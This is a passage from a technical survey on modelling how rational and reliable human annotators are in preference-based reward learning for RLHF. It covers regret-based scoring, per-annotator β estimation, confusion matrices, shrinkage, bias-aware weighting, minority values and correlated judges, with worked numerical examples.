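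Dandekar and colleagues argue that annotators should ideally judge by what the program will be able to achieve, and they tested this with simulated annotators in a grid with cliffs. When the program never moved at random, its average return was 7.9 if annotators assumed this and between 1.7 and 3.5 if they expected random moves. When it moved at random half the time, its average return was −7.4 if they assumed the true rate. If they assumed flawless play, it learned to walk too close to the edge and averaged −8.5. But the correct assumption wasn't always best. At 10% random moves, the program averaged 1.5 when annotators assumed the true rate and 3.1 when they assumed flawless play.

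Other recent methods rely on different assumptions about what annotators expect. Because annotators may not know the optimal policy, *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) assumes they expect the program to keep behaving roughly as it does in the segment. It adds the resulting future reward to the reward collected. Annotators need to know less under this assumption, but a short clip may be poor evidence of how the program behaves elsewhere.

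Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply regret to unfinished chains of reasoning. Their score is the gap between the best achievable result and the result that the program that wrote the reasoning would go on to achieve. A correct but unpromising start to a proof can therefore score badly. They report better results on mathematics and on human preference data. This shows that the score is useful for training, but it is only indirect evidence that people judge this way.

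### Changing the score people use

An observer can try to influence the score instead of guessing it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the delivery grid in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, and compared each intervention with a control group.

| Intervention | People per group | Moved answers towards partial return? | Moved answers towards regret? |
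|---|---|---|---|
| Display each segment's score | 39 to 43 | yes | yes |
| Teach people to calculate the score | 10 | yes | yes |
| Teach it, then switch to a new task | 10 | yes | no |
| Reword the question | 9 | slightly | no significant effect |

Displaying the score works only if the observer already knows the reward function, so it has little practical use. Teaching is more realistic, but people who had learned to calculate regret found it harder to stay focused and to apply the method to a new task. Their answers may also have had less room to move towards regret, because in the new task the answers of people with no such training already fitted regret better than the answers of people trained on partial return fitted partial return.

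The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret. In a version of the grid with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers also asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would allow for luck. This moved answers significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. The tests treated each answer as a separate data point even though only nine or ten people gave them, so the smaller effects are uncertain.

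Training people to follow the assumed model also doesn't guarantee that the observer learns the right goals. People trained in the original task to use partial return gave answers that fitted that model well but produced poor reward functions. The researchers attribute this to ambiguities in partial return itself.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting both kinds of judgement. For the lottery, comparing outcomes shows that people would rather win than lose, and comparing decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake. For segments A and B, an observer could ask which driver earned more and which drove better. Answering "A" to the first question and "B" to the second would be consistent, and only the second answer would be evidence about who acted optimally.

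## Estimating how reliable each annotator is

Preference datasets usually combine answers from many annotators, some much more careful than others. An observer who pools these answers under a single β gives every vote the same weight. Suppose the observer knows that one of two answers, A or B, is better by 1 point, and starts with even odds on which it is. An annotator with β = 2 votes for A, and two annotators with β = 0.2 vote for B. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, each vote shifts the log-odds by the annotator's β times the gap, so the log-odds in favour of A are

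2 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.6

This gives A a probability of 0.83, although the majority chose B. If all three annotators had the same positive β, B would be more probable. Ten votes from annotators with β = 0.2 are needed to cancel one from the careful annotator.

Pooling also distorts the size of the inferred gaps. Suppose the same three people compare many pairs. An answer that is better by 1 point gets 66% of their votes, and one that is better by 3 points gets 76%. An observer who fitted a single β would conclude that the second gap was 1.8 times the first, when it is really 3 times. The careful annotator makes almost no mistakes on the wider gap, so nearly all the remaining errors come from the other two annotators' carelessness, and the observer wrongly attributes those errors to a smaller gap.

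The usual fix is to keep the Bradley–Terry rule but give each annotator their own β. Liu and colleagues note that this still treats a person as equally reliable on every kind of prompt.

### Fitting the rewards and the annotators together

An observer who already knows every annotator's β still has to decide whom to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that the most rational annotator is often not the best choice. Suppose the observer is sure that A is better than B, but not whether the gap is 0.5 or 1.5 points. An annotator with β = 20 picks A more than 99.99% of the time in both cases, so their answer reveals almost nothing about the size of the gap. An annotator with β = 2 picks A 73% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 95% if it is 1.5, so their answer is more informative.

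Barnett and colleagues tested this with 21 simulated annotators, whose β values ran from 0 to 4, and an observer learning how much they valued cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food in restaurants. Choosing the annotator with the greatest expected benefit at each step worked better than always asking the most rational one. It was best to ask annotators with a high β at first, to learn which restaurants were better, and annotators with a lower β later, to learn by how much. All the annotators had the same tastes, and the researchers left differing tastes to future work.

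The observer rarely knows β in advance. Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, estimate β together with the value of each option, without calibration data. They assume that everyone shares the same values, which makes the ratios between people's β identifiable.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give a fast algorithm for this kind of joint fit. Their β runs from −1, for someone who tends to pick the worse item, through 0, for someone who clicks at random, to 1, for an ideal annotator. The algorithm works as follows:

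1. Start with a guess for every reward and every β.
2. For each comparison, take the current gap d, which is the chosen item's reward minus the rejected item's. Multiply it by the annotator's β to get η, and calculate the weight κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η), or 1/4 if η is zero.
3. Set each annotator's β to Σd / (2 Σκd²), summed over that person's comparisons.
4. Keep these β values fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the rewards. Annotators with a β near zero have little influence here.
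5. Alternate between steps 3 and 4 until the estimates settle. Then rescale the rewards to a standard spread, adjust β to match, and return to step 2.

The weights turn the Bradley–Terry formula into a quadratic, so steps 3 and 4 have exact solutions. Suppose an annotator has judged ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, and chosen the better item seven times. The sum of d is 7 − 3 = 4. If β starts at 1 and the rewards are held fixed, the estimate moves to 0.87 and then to 0.85, very close to the ln(0.7/0.3) that calibration would give.

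The rescaling in step 5 fixes the scale of the rewards, which the comparisons don't determine. To fix the sign, the observer has to assume that most people are trying to pick the better item. Each round improves the fit, but the algorithm may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

The benefit depends on how bad the worst annotators are. In one dataset, 4,091 workers had judged which of two faces was older, and the researchers compared the inferred order with real ages. The joint fit ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, against 79.01% for a pooled Bradley–Terry model, but the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the pooled model got much worse and the joint fit stayed accurate. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the joint fit scored 69.6% and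 the pooled model 68.0%.

### Confusion matrices

A confusion matrix lists the probability of each label an annotator might give for each possible true preference, so it can describe an annotator who says "tie" whenever a decision is hard, which a single β can't. In 1979, Dawid and Skene introduced a way to estimate these matrices without knowing the true labels. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies their method to comparisons between language models' answers.

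Suppose three annotators compare answers A and B, and each says "A", "B" or "tie". One is careful and gives the correct label 80% of the time and each wrong label 10% of the time. When one answer is better, the other two annotators each pick it 50% of the time, the worse one 40% and "tie" 10%. When the answers are equally good, they say "tie" 20% of the time and otherwise pick a side at random. The careful annotator votes for A and the others vote for B.

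| True preference | Prior | Careful annotator says A | Both others say B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 × 0.4 | 79.5% |
| Tie | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 × 0.4 | 5.0% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.5 | 15.5% |

The observer then uses these posteriors to update the matrices. This comparison adds 0.795 to the number of times the careful annotator said A when A was better, and the same amount to the number of times each of the others said B when A was better. The observer divides each total by the expected number of comparisons with that true preference to get new matrices, uses them to compute new posteriors, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

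Huang and colleagues average the three probabilities of a correct label to get a reliability score, here 0.8 for the careful annotator and 0.4 for each of the others. They use the scores to decide how much each comparison should count in training. If p is the share of the total reliability on one side, ignoring ties, then

agreement s = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

weight = ½ × (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

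where λ is a setting chosen by the researchers. In the example, both sides have a total reliability of 0.8, so s is 0 and the weight is ½, the lowest possible. This is hard to square with the 79.5% probability that A is better. The posterior multiplies the evidence from each vote, but the weight only adds up reliability scores, so two weak votes count as much as one strong one. The effect is mild, since a fully contested comparison still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one.

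They tested the method on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, and on 11,824 comparisons from HelpSteer2. One test used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward function. With MultiPref as the training data, the method raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on a benchmark of difficult questions from 43.7% to 46.6%, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came with SimPO, another training method. Training Llama on HelpSteer2 with SimPO alone cut its win rate from 36.9% to 6.1%. With the reliability estimates added, the win rate fell only to 26.1%.

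Some of the improvement probably came from discarding doubtful comparisons rather than from knowing which annotators were reliable. The method classed 29% of MultiPref comparisons as ties and left them out of training, compared with 12% classed as ties under equal weighting. Simply removing the comparisons in which annotators had reported the least confidence raised Llama's score from 43.7% to 45.2%, about half of the full gain.

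The scores themselves are also uncertain. They averaged 0.65 on MultiPref, and most of the annotators who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few comparisons. HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each answer, so the researchers treated all answers in the same position in the list as one person's. Those scores ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, but they can't show whether any individual was careful. The method allows for ties but has no other measure of difficulty, so someone who gets many close comparisons can look worse than an equally skilled colleague, despite Huang and colleagues' claim that it doesn't penalise people for labelling ambiguous comparisons.

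### Annotators who give few labels

An observer with only a few answers from someone can combine that person's estimate with the average for the group. This is called shrinkage:

shrunken estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × group average

ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

Here τ² is the variance of the true β across people, and V is the sampling variance of this person's estimate. Someone who picks the better option in 16 of 20 comparisons with a gap of 1 has an estimated β of 1.39 and a V of about 0.31. If the group's average β is 0.8 and τ² is 0.16, then ω is 0.34 and the shrunken estimate is 1.0. If the person had picked the better option in 160 of 200 comparisons, ω would be 0.84 and the shrunken estimate would be 1.29.

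Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to a different kind of variation between annotators, the way they use a rating scale. A reward model, trained on everyone's preferences, first gives each answer a score. Raj then fits a straight line for each person:

rating = slope × score from the reward model + offset + noise

A person who gives generous ratings has a high offset, and one who puts everything between 60 and 80 has a low slope. Some of the spread in fitted slopes between people is only noise, so Raj estimates τ² for the slopes by subtracting the average sampling variance from the variance of the fitted slopes. The method then shrinks each slope and offset towards the group average.

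In PRISM, a public dataset, people rated language models' answers from 0 to 100. For 1,394 of these people, the typical error in predicting a rating was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each person, and 23.3 with shrinkage. Most of the gain came from treating people separately. On a dataset of harm ratings, the full method reduced the error by 9.7%. Part of the improvement remained even when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores, because knowing that someone gives high ratings helps predict their next rating, whatever they are rating.

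The method predicted the same preferred answer in each pair with or without shrinkage, and it was right about 68% of pairs. The predictions must match if the slope is positive, because a rising straight line never reverses the order of two scores. The slope alone also doesn't measure how rational a person is. Someone who only uses ratings between 60 and 80 may rank answers very carefully, and to find out, the observer has to compare the slope with the noise around the line.

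### A rationality level for each answer

Even a careful person can fall for a trick question. In a famous example, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and say whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although it can't be more likely than the first. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lowers β for individual answers like this one:

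β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

D is a language model's estimate of the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. β falls to one half when D reaches the threshold θ, and k sets how sharply it falls. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, β is 0.98 when D is 0.1 and 0.02 when D is 0.9. D depends on the person's answer as well as the question, so someone who gets the Linda problem right keeps a high β.

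The researchers tested this on questions designed to provoke such biases, using simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. On the larger dataset, a language model chose the correct answer 42% of the time before training, 2% after training with β fixed at 1, and 68% after training with the adjusted β. When the simulated annotators preferred the biased answer only half the time, the model chose correctly 48% of the time after training with the fixed β and 83% with the adjusted β. On a smaller dataset, the figures were about 10% with a fixed β and 49% with the adjusted β, but there were only 21 test questions.

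Lowering β equally for every answer didn't help, because this changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not their order. If three votes favour the biased answer and one favours the correct answer, the correct answer gets the higher reward only if the β of its vote exceeds the sum of the other three. D values such as 0.4 for the correct choice and 0.6 for the biased one are too close together, because they give the vote for the correct answer a β of 0.73 and each vote for the biased answer a β of 0.27, which adds up to 0.81.

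The method therefore depends heavily on how well the language model recognises biases. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points for the 21 types of bias that the model detected over 85% of the time, and by at most 1 point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time. The method also relied on some known answers. For each type of bias, the researchers used 20 examples with known answers to check whether the scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed them if so. They also used known answers to choose k and θ.

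They acknowledge that overruling people's stated preferences risks paternalism, but defend doing so where psychologists have long shown that people reason badly. This defence works for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer. On a question of taste, though, lowering β whenever an annotator's answer differed from a language model's would only replace the annotator's view with the model's output.

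### Error or different values

Most of these methods treat disagreement as error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, finds that confusion-matrix models generally do this, because they assume that each item has one hidden label and that disagreement is noise around it. Huang and colleagues say that the hidden preference in their method is only a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer, but their formula still lowers the estimated reliability of anyone who departs from it.

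An annotator with unusual values can therefore look careless. Suppose half of the comparisons are between an accurate and an inaccurate answer, and half are between a long and a short one. Everyone prefers accurate answers by 1 point. Most people also prefer long answers by 1 point, but one annotator prefers short answers by the same amount. With a β of 2, this annotator agrees with the shared reward function 88% of the time on accuracy and 12% of the time on length, or 50% overall. The best-fitting β is zero, the value for someone who clicks at random. The observer would then ignore all of this annotator's votes, including those on accuracy, which are as reliable as anyone else's.

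Estimating β separately for each topic would reveal the problem. The annotator would have a β of 2 on accuracy and −2 on length, and a careless person is unlikely to produce that pattern.

The most direct test is to ask people the same question twice. If p is an annotator's probability of choosing A, and p varies from person to person, then

P(two different people disagree) − P(one person gives two different answers) = 2 × the variance of p

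*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves an equivalent result. The following three groups all split their votes evenly between A and B.

| Group | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks at random | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Half prefer A by 1 point and half prefer B by 1 point, all with β = 2 | 50% | 21% | 29 points |
| Half always choose A and half always choose B | 50% | 0% | 50 points |

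With one vote per person, the observer couldn't tell these groups apart, and many datasets have this limitation. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studies HateXplain, in which three annotators judged whether each post was hateful or merely offensive. It notes that a two-to-one split may reflect a real difference in what people consider hateful, or one annotator misreading the post.

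Repeated questions have to be far enough apart that people don't remember their earlier answer. Even then, a large difference shows only that people disagree consistently, which may be because they repeat the same errors rather than because their values differ. Someone who falls for the Linda problem today will probably fall for it again next month. Questions with known answers help distinguish errors from differences in values. An annotator who does well on those but regularly disagrees with the majority on other questions is more likely to have different values, provided both sets of questions test the same skills.

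The observer can also check whether the dissenters agree with one another. Two people who click at random agree on half the comparisons, while two people with β = 2 who both prefer short answers by 1 point agree on 79%. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators by how often they agree, and describes a model from 2014 that sorts workers into communities while estimating their reliability. Agreement within a group doesn't prove shared values, though, because its members may have misread the instructions in the same way.

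There is good evidence that some disagreement among annotators is more than noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who concluded this about judgements of whether one sentence follows from another, which don't obviously involve values. For more subjective tasks, it cites evidence that people's beliefs and identities affect what they find offensive.

### When down-weighting silences a minority

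Suppose seven annotators prefer long answers by 1 point and three prefer short ones by 1 point, all with β = 2. If the observer pools their votes, 65% favour long answers, so the inferred preference is fairly weak. If the observer instead fits a β for each person, the three dissenters get a β of −2. The inferred reward function is then the same as if all ten people preferred long answers, because the dissenters' votes for short answers now count as evidence for long ones.

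*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does something similar with individual comparisons. Each has a weight w, the probability that the annotator reported the true preference rather than its opposite. A weight of 1 counts the vote as reported, ½ ignores it and 0 reverses it. With a separate weight for every comparison, the model could fit any set of votes, so the method relies on the assumption that most votes are reliable, and it lowers the weights of the minority that doesn't fit. An observer could rule out weights below ½ and negative values of β, but annotators who consistently disagree with the majority would still have almost no influence.

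This is harmless when the majority is right about a matter of fact, such as which of two people is older. But on questions of taste or values it suppresses the minority's views, which is a problem if the observer wants a reward function that represents everyone. The problem is worst when the dissenters are consistent, because the model then assigns a higher probability to their being wrong.

Returning to a single β doesn't solve the problem, because a group of people with different values may have no consistent preferences as a whole. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example in which two-thirds of votes favour answer A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds C over A. No reward function can fit these votes, because A would need a higher reward than B, B than C, and C than A. The pattern can arise from three equal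 groups that rank the answers ABC, BCA and CAB. If the observer gives each group its own β, treating one group's ranking as the truth and the other two groups as unreliable improves the fit, but by the same amount whichever group the observer picks.

A better approach is to fit a separate reward function for each group and estimate each annotator's β using their own group's reward function. The three people who like short answers would then have a β of 2, like everyone else. This takes more data. If every annotator has a separate reward function, though, anyone who makes the same mistake every time looks perfectly reliable. Shrinkage is a compromise that keeps each person's reward function close to their group's until there is enough evidence to move it.

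The observer also has to decide whose preferences to estimate. Liu and colleagues list an average over everyone, the preferences of a subgroup, those of each individual, and a compromise that is robust to disagreement. The observer can repeat questions and find that three people in ten consistently want shorter answers. But if a system gives everyone the same answers, estimating β can't determine whether it would be fair to shorten them.

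## Checking the independence assumptions

An observer who multiplies probabilities treats each piece of evidence as new. If several pieces share a cause, the observer counts it more than once and usually becomes too confident. The methods described so far rely on seven independence assumptions.

| Assumption | Formula | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| One person's labels are independent, given the truth | P(labels ∣ truth) = Π P(label ∣ truth) | Ask for the same label again and count how often it changes |
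| The label and the trajectory are independent, given whether the action was optimal (o) | P(label, trajectory ∣ o) = P(label ∣ o) × P(trajectory ∣ o) | Compare labels for the same action after good and bad luck |
| Errors at successive steps are independent, given the state | P(action ∣ state, history) = P(action ∣ state) | See whether past actions in a state predict the next one |
| Annotators err independently | P(votes ∣ truth) = Π P(vote ∣ truth) | Count the items that everyone gets wrong |
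| Feedback doesn't depend on the learner's current policy | P(label ∣ state, action, policy) = P(label ∣ state, action) | Show people the same action after good and bad behaviour |
| The rationality level doesn't depend on the goal | P(β ∣ r) = P(β) | Measure β for several known goals |
| Adding an option leaves the odds between the others unchanged | P(x)/P(y) is the same in every choice set that contains x and y | Add a near-copy of one option |

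### Five labels that agree

Suppose an action has received five "right" labels, the feedback consistency C is 0.8, and the prior odds are even. If the labels are independent, each multiplies the odds by 4, so the odds become 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1, and the probability that the action is optimal is 0.999. If all five labels copy one source, they count as only one label, and the probability is 0.8.

The single source can be one teacher's misunderstanding. A teacher who has misread the rules may always be right about four-fifths of the actions and always wrong about the rest. Their C is 0.8, but asking them about the same action five times reveals no more than asking once. Repeated labels expose this, because independent errors would make two labels for the same action disagree 32% of the time. In general,

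P(two labels disagree) = 2 × C × (1 − C) × (1 − φ)

where φ is the correlation between the errors. If the labels disagree only 16% of the time, φ is 0.5. The observer needs an estimate of C for this, but doesn't need to know the right answer for the actions in question.

A label can also duplicate evidence from the trajectory, and the multiplication that Griffith and colleagues use then counts that evidence twice. Suppose a player wins 70% of games after an optimal move and 40% after a bad one. The teacher waits for the result and says "right" if the player won. After a win, the result and the label each seem to favour "optimal" by 7 to 4. An observer who multiplies them gets odds of 49 to 16, or a 75% probability that the move was optimal. The correct figure is 64%, because the label only repeats the result. Collecting labels before anyone knows the result avoids the problem. If it is too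 late for that, the observer can replace P(label | optimal) with P(label | optimal, result).

### Four walks or one habit

In the Boltzmann model, a person who made a mistake yesterday is no more likely to make the same mistake today. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who takes route A to work four days in a row, although route B is shorter. An observer who knows the goal and uses the Boltzmann model will still predict route B on the fifth day.

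If the observer doesn't know which route the person prefers, the same assumption makes the evidence look too strong. Suppose the person prefers either A or B by 1 point, with equal prior probability, and β is 1. If four walks along A were independent choices, they would raise the probability that the person prefers A from 50% to 98%. But if the person made one Boltzmann choice when they started the job and has followed it on 90% of days since, the four walks raise the probability only to 73%, the same as a single independent choice would.

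Laidlaw and Dragan allow for habits by applying the Boltzmann rule to whole policies:

P(policy) ∝ P₀(policy) × exp(β × expected return of the policy)

The starting distribution P₀ favours policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Each action the observer sees then raises the probability of the policies that were likely to produce it. There are too many policies to list, so a neural network generates them from random numbers.

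They tested this on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the ordinary Boltzmann model predicted people's moves no better than chance. The new model did nearly as well as one trained to imitate human players, although it learned about each person from less than three minutes of play. The researchers knew the goal of the game, so this doesn't test whether the model helps to infer unknown goals. Habits may not explain all of the improvement. In a simulated task, the new model also did better for walkers who randomly chose which way to go around an obstacle on each trip, because it learned that they never turned back halfway.

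A single decision can also determine many steps of one trajectory. Cundy and Filan imagine a taxi driver who reaches a destination by first driving to their own workplace next door, because they know the way there. If that route includes ten inefficient turns, an observer who multiplies the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent counts ten separate mistakes, even though the driver chose only one plan. Allowing for such plans made it much easier to predict the goals of people playing Wikispeedia, a game in which players follow links from one Wikipedia article to reach another.

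Lerner points out that separate attempts at a task stop being independent if people improve with practice. Comparing early attempts with late ones would reveal any such improvement.

### Annotators who make the same mistakes

Observers often combine several annotators in the hope that their errors will cancel out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven companies. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The effective number of independent votes among k annotators is

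n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where φ is the average correlation between two annotators' errors. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independence predicted fewer than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and a predicted 94% for nine independent voters.

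Hard questions can make independent annotators fail together, so Kohli checked whether difficulty explained the correlation. The check randomly swapped each model's errors between items of similar difficulty, which kept the effect of difficulty but removed any other link between the models. The average correlation fell to 0.06. Part of the correlation that difficulty doesn't explain may come from the answer key, since the nine models could share a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes.

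By the same measure, ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8. Kohli calculated this by drawing labels at random from all the answers to each item, which mixes up the individuals. The figure therefore reflects how ambiguous the items were and can't be used to detect particular people who share a bias.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that an observer who ignores dependence between annotators can keep making mistakes however many annotators there are, even if each is better than chance. In a simplified example, annotators follow one another when an email is a scam, and 90% of them give the same label. That label is "scam" 70% of the time and "safe" 30% of the time. When an email is safe, each annotator independently labels it "safe" with probability 0.6.

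Now suppose 90 of 100 annotators say "safe". The email is almost certainly a scam, because 100 independent annotators would almost never produce such a large majority. An observer who assumes independence will instead be almost certain that the email is safe. This observer misses 30% of scams, even with a million annotators.

### Annotators whose state changes

Annotators' preferences can also drift together because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that long exposure to distressing material may change which answers annotators prefer. They keep the Bradley–Terry rule but let the reward r(answer | s) depend on the annotator's state s, which includes mood and attention.

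If a fraction f of the judgements are made in a changed state, and that state raises the probability of preferring answer 1 by δ, the overall probability rises by f × δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a probability of 50% becomes 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions will not remove this shift, even if the annotators are independent.

Correlation between annotators is a separate problem that makes the average less precise without biasing it. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, their average is about as precise as that of 48 independent annotators.

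Training can enlarge a shift of three points. The shift raises the inferred reward gap by 0.12, and the usual formula for training a language model on inferred rewards then multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the penalty for departing from the original model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present all this as a hypothesis, and their figures are illustrations rather than measurements. The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderators, and it isn't known how often people who compare answers work under similar conditions. They suggest looking for four patterns in preference data:

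- One annotator's preferences change during a session.
- Preferences drift over weeks or months.
- Many annotators change at once, for example when the amount of distressing material rises.
- The changes are largest on sensitive topics such as abuse or grief.

The hypothesis becomes less plausible if the drift disappears once the observer controls for changes in topic, instructions and the model that wrote the answers. Another planned test would measure how emotionally validating public models are when users are in distress. That test is less direct, because a company may have made its model warmer on purpose. The most informative experiment mentioned would compare people's judgements under neutral and stressful conditions.

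### Feedback that depends on the learner

Advise treats a label as a comment on the action alone, but a teacher may praise a mediocre action because it is an improvement. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) by asking people to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square as quickly as possible without crossing green ones. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, a middling dog took a needlessly long way around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

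Each participant saw the dog behave in one of these ways for two rounds. In the third round, every dog followed the middling route. The researchers compared the feedback participants gave for the first step of that round, on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Middling | −18.3 | −23.5 |
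| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

Participants in all three groups saw the dog take the same step, but they tended to praise it after bad behaviour and punish it otherwise. The group that saw bad behaviour differed significantly from each of the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other. The researchers had told participants how well their dog was already trained, which may have encouraged participants to judge by comparison.

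Policy-dependent feedback can mislead Advise. Early in training, praise for a mediocre action looks like evidence that the action is optimal. Later, as the learner improves, the teacher labels the same action "wrong". Ten labels of each kind cancel out and leave the observer at 50%, although the teacher may have applied a consistent standard throughout.

MacGlashan and colleagues model feedback as the advantage of an action over the learner's current policy π:

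A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Q^π(s, a) is the total reward expected from taking action a and then following π, and V^π(s) is the total expected from following π throughout. Regret instead measures advantage against perfect play. Suppose three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10, and the learner's later behaviour doesn't change.

| What the learner nearly always does | Feedback for the action worth 0 | Worth 5 | Worth 10 |
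|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action worth 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes the action worth 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes the action worth 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

Feedback for the middling action goes from positive to negative as the learner improves. Praise for the best action fades to zero once the learner always takes it. Earlier studies found that trainers give less feedback over time, but the trainers may simply have been getting tired.

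The dog experiment fits this model only partly. The model predicts feedback of about zero for a middling step that follows middling behaviour, but people gave −18.3, significantly below zero. People may punish a learner for failing to improve. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy than that people calculate advantages.

The researchers' learning algorithm, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans (COACH), uses feedback f to adjust the settings θ of the learner's policy:

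change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here α sets the size of each adjustment, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction that makes the action more probable. Praise moves θ in that direction and punishment moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) stops common actions from having more influence just because they receive feedback more often. If feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy improves until it reaches a local optimum, where no small change would make it better.

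One of the researchers used COACH to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. TAMER, an earlier algorithm that treats feedback as a fixed score for the action, learned only the three simplest. In one test, the trainer rewarded the robot many times for staying still near a ball. When the trainer later gave a single reward for staying still, the robot moved off, because TAMER treated the smaller reward as a lower score. With COACH, any reward for an action makes that action more likely. The comparison involved one expert trainer, so it is weak evidence of how the algorithms would perform with ordinary users.

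COACH changes a policy and doesn't calculate the probability that an action was optimal. An observer who wants that probability could put the learner's policy into the likelihood:

P("right" | s, a, π) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × A^π(s, a)))

A "right" label is then evidence that the action was better than the learner's usual behaviour, but not that it was optimal unless the learner was already good.

### One rationality level for every goal

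The prior P(r) × P(β) is wrong if people take more care over goals that matter more to them. A β measured in a game played for points would then be too low for more important choices, and an observer who used it for those choices would overestimate the strength of the person's preferences.

An observer can check whether β depends on the goal by measuring it for several known goals. Suppose a person makes 200 comparisons for each of two goals, always between options 1 point apart, and the estimates of β are 1 and 2. The standard error of the difference is 0.27, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. β also varied between goals for Ghosal and colleagues' simulated optimists.

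If β varies, the observer can use a hierarchical model, which gives each goal its own β and assumes that these values come from a common distribution:

log β for each goal ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The observer estimates μ and τ from the known goals. For a new goal, they start from the whole distribution rather than a single number. If τ is large, calibration does little to predict how careful the person will be next time.

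### Nine detours or one

Luce's assumption that other options don't affect the odds between two is known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Boltzmann model satisfies it, because those odds depend only on β and the difference in value. Cundy and Filan list this principle among those that the model violates, but the reverse is true. (In a sequence of choices, adding an option later on can still change the odds of an earlier choice, as the loop around the pond did for the commuter, because it changes the values of the earlier actions.)

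People often violate the principle. *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library* (2023) notes that many people are dissatisfied with it as an axiom in Luce's derivation. *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads* (2026) traces the standard counterexample to Gérard Debreu, who argued in 1960 that a near-copy of one option should take most of its share from the option it resembles. In the Boltzmann model, the near-copy reduces every option's share by the same proportion.

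For someone measuring rationality, this makes the estimate depend on how they count the options. Suppose a direct path is worth 1 point and competes with nine almost identical detours worth 0. A person takes the direct path 73% of the time. If the detours count as one option, the best-fitting β is ln(0.73/0.27), or 1. If they count as nine, it is

β = ln(9 × 0.73/0.27) ≈ 3.2

The person behaves the same way in both cases, but the second observer considers them much more rational. With 90 detours, the estimate would be 5.5. This is a serious problem for movement through space, where the number of slightly different paths is unlimited and the number counted depends on how finely the observer divides them.

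Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, reduce the weight of paths that resemble many others:

P(path) ∝ exp(β × value of the path) / Σ s(path, other path)

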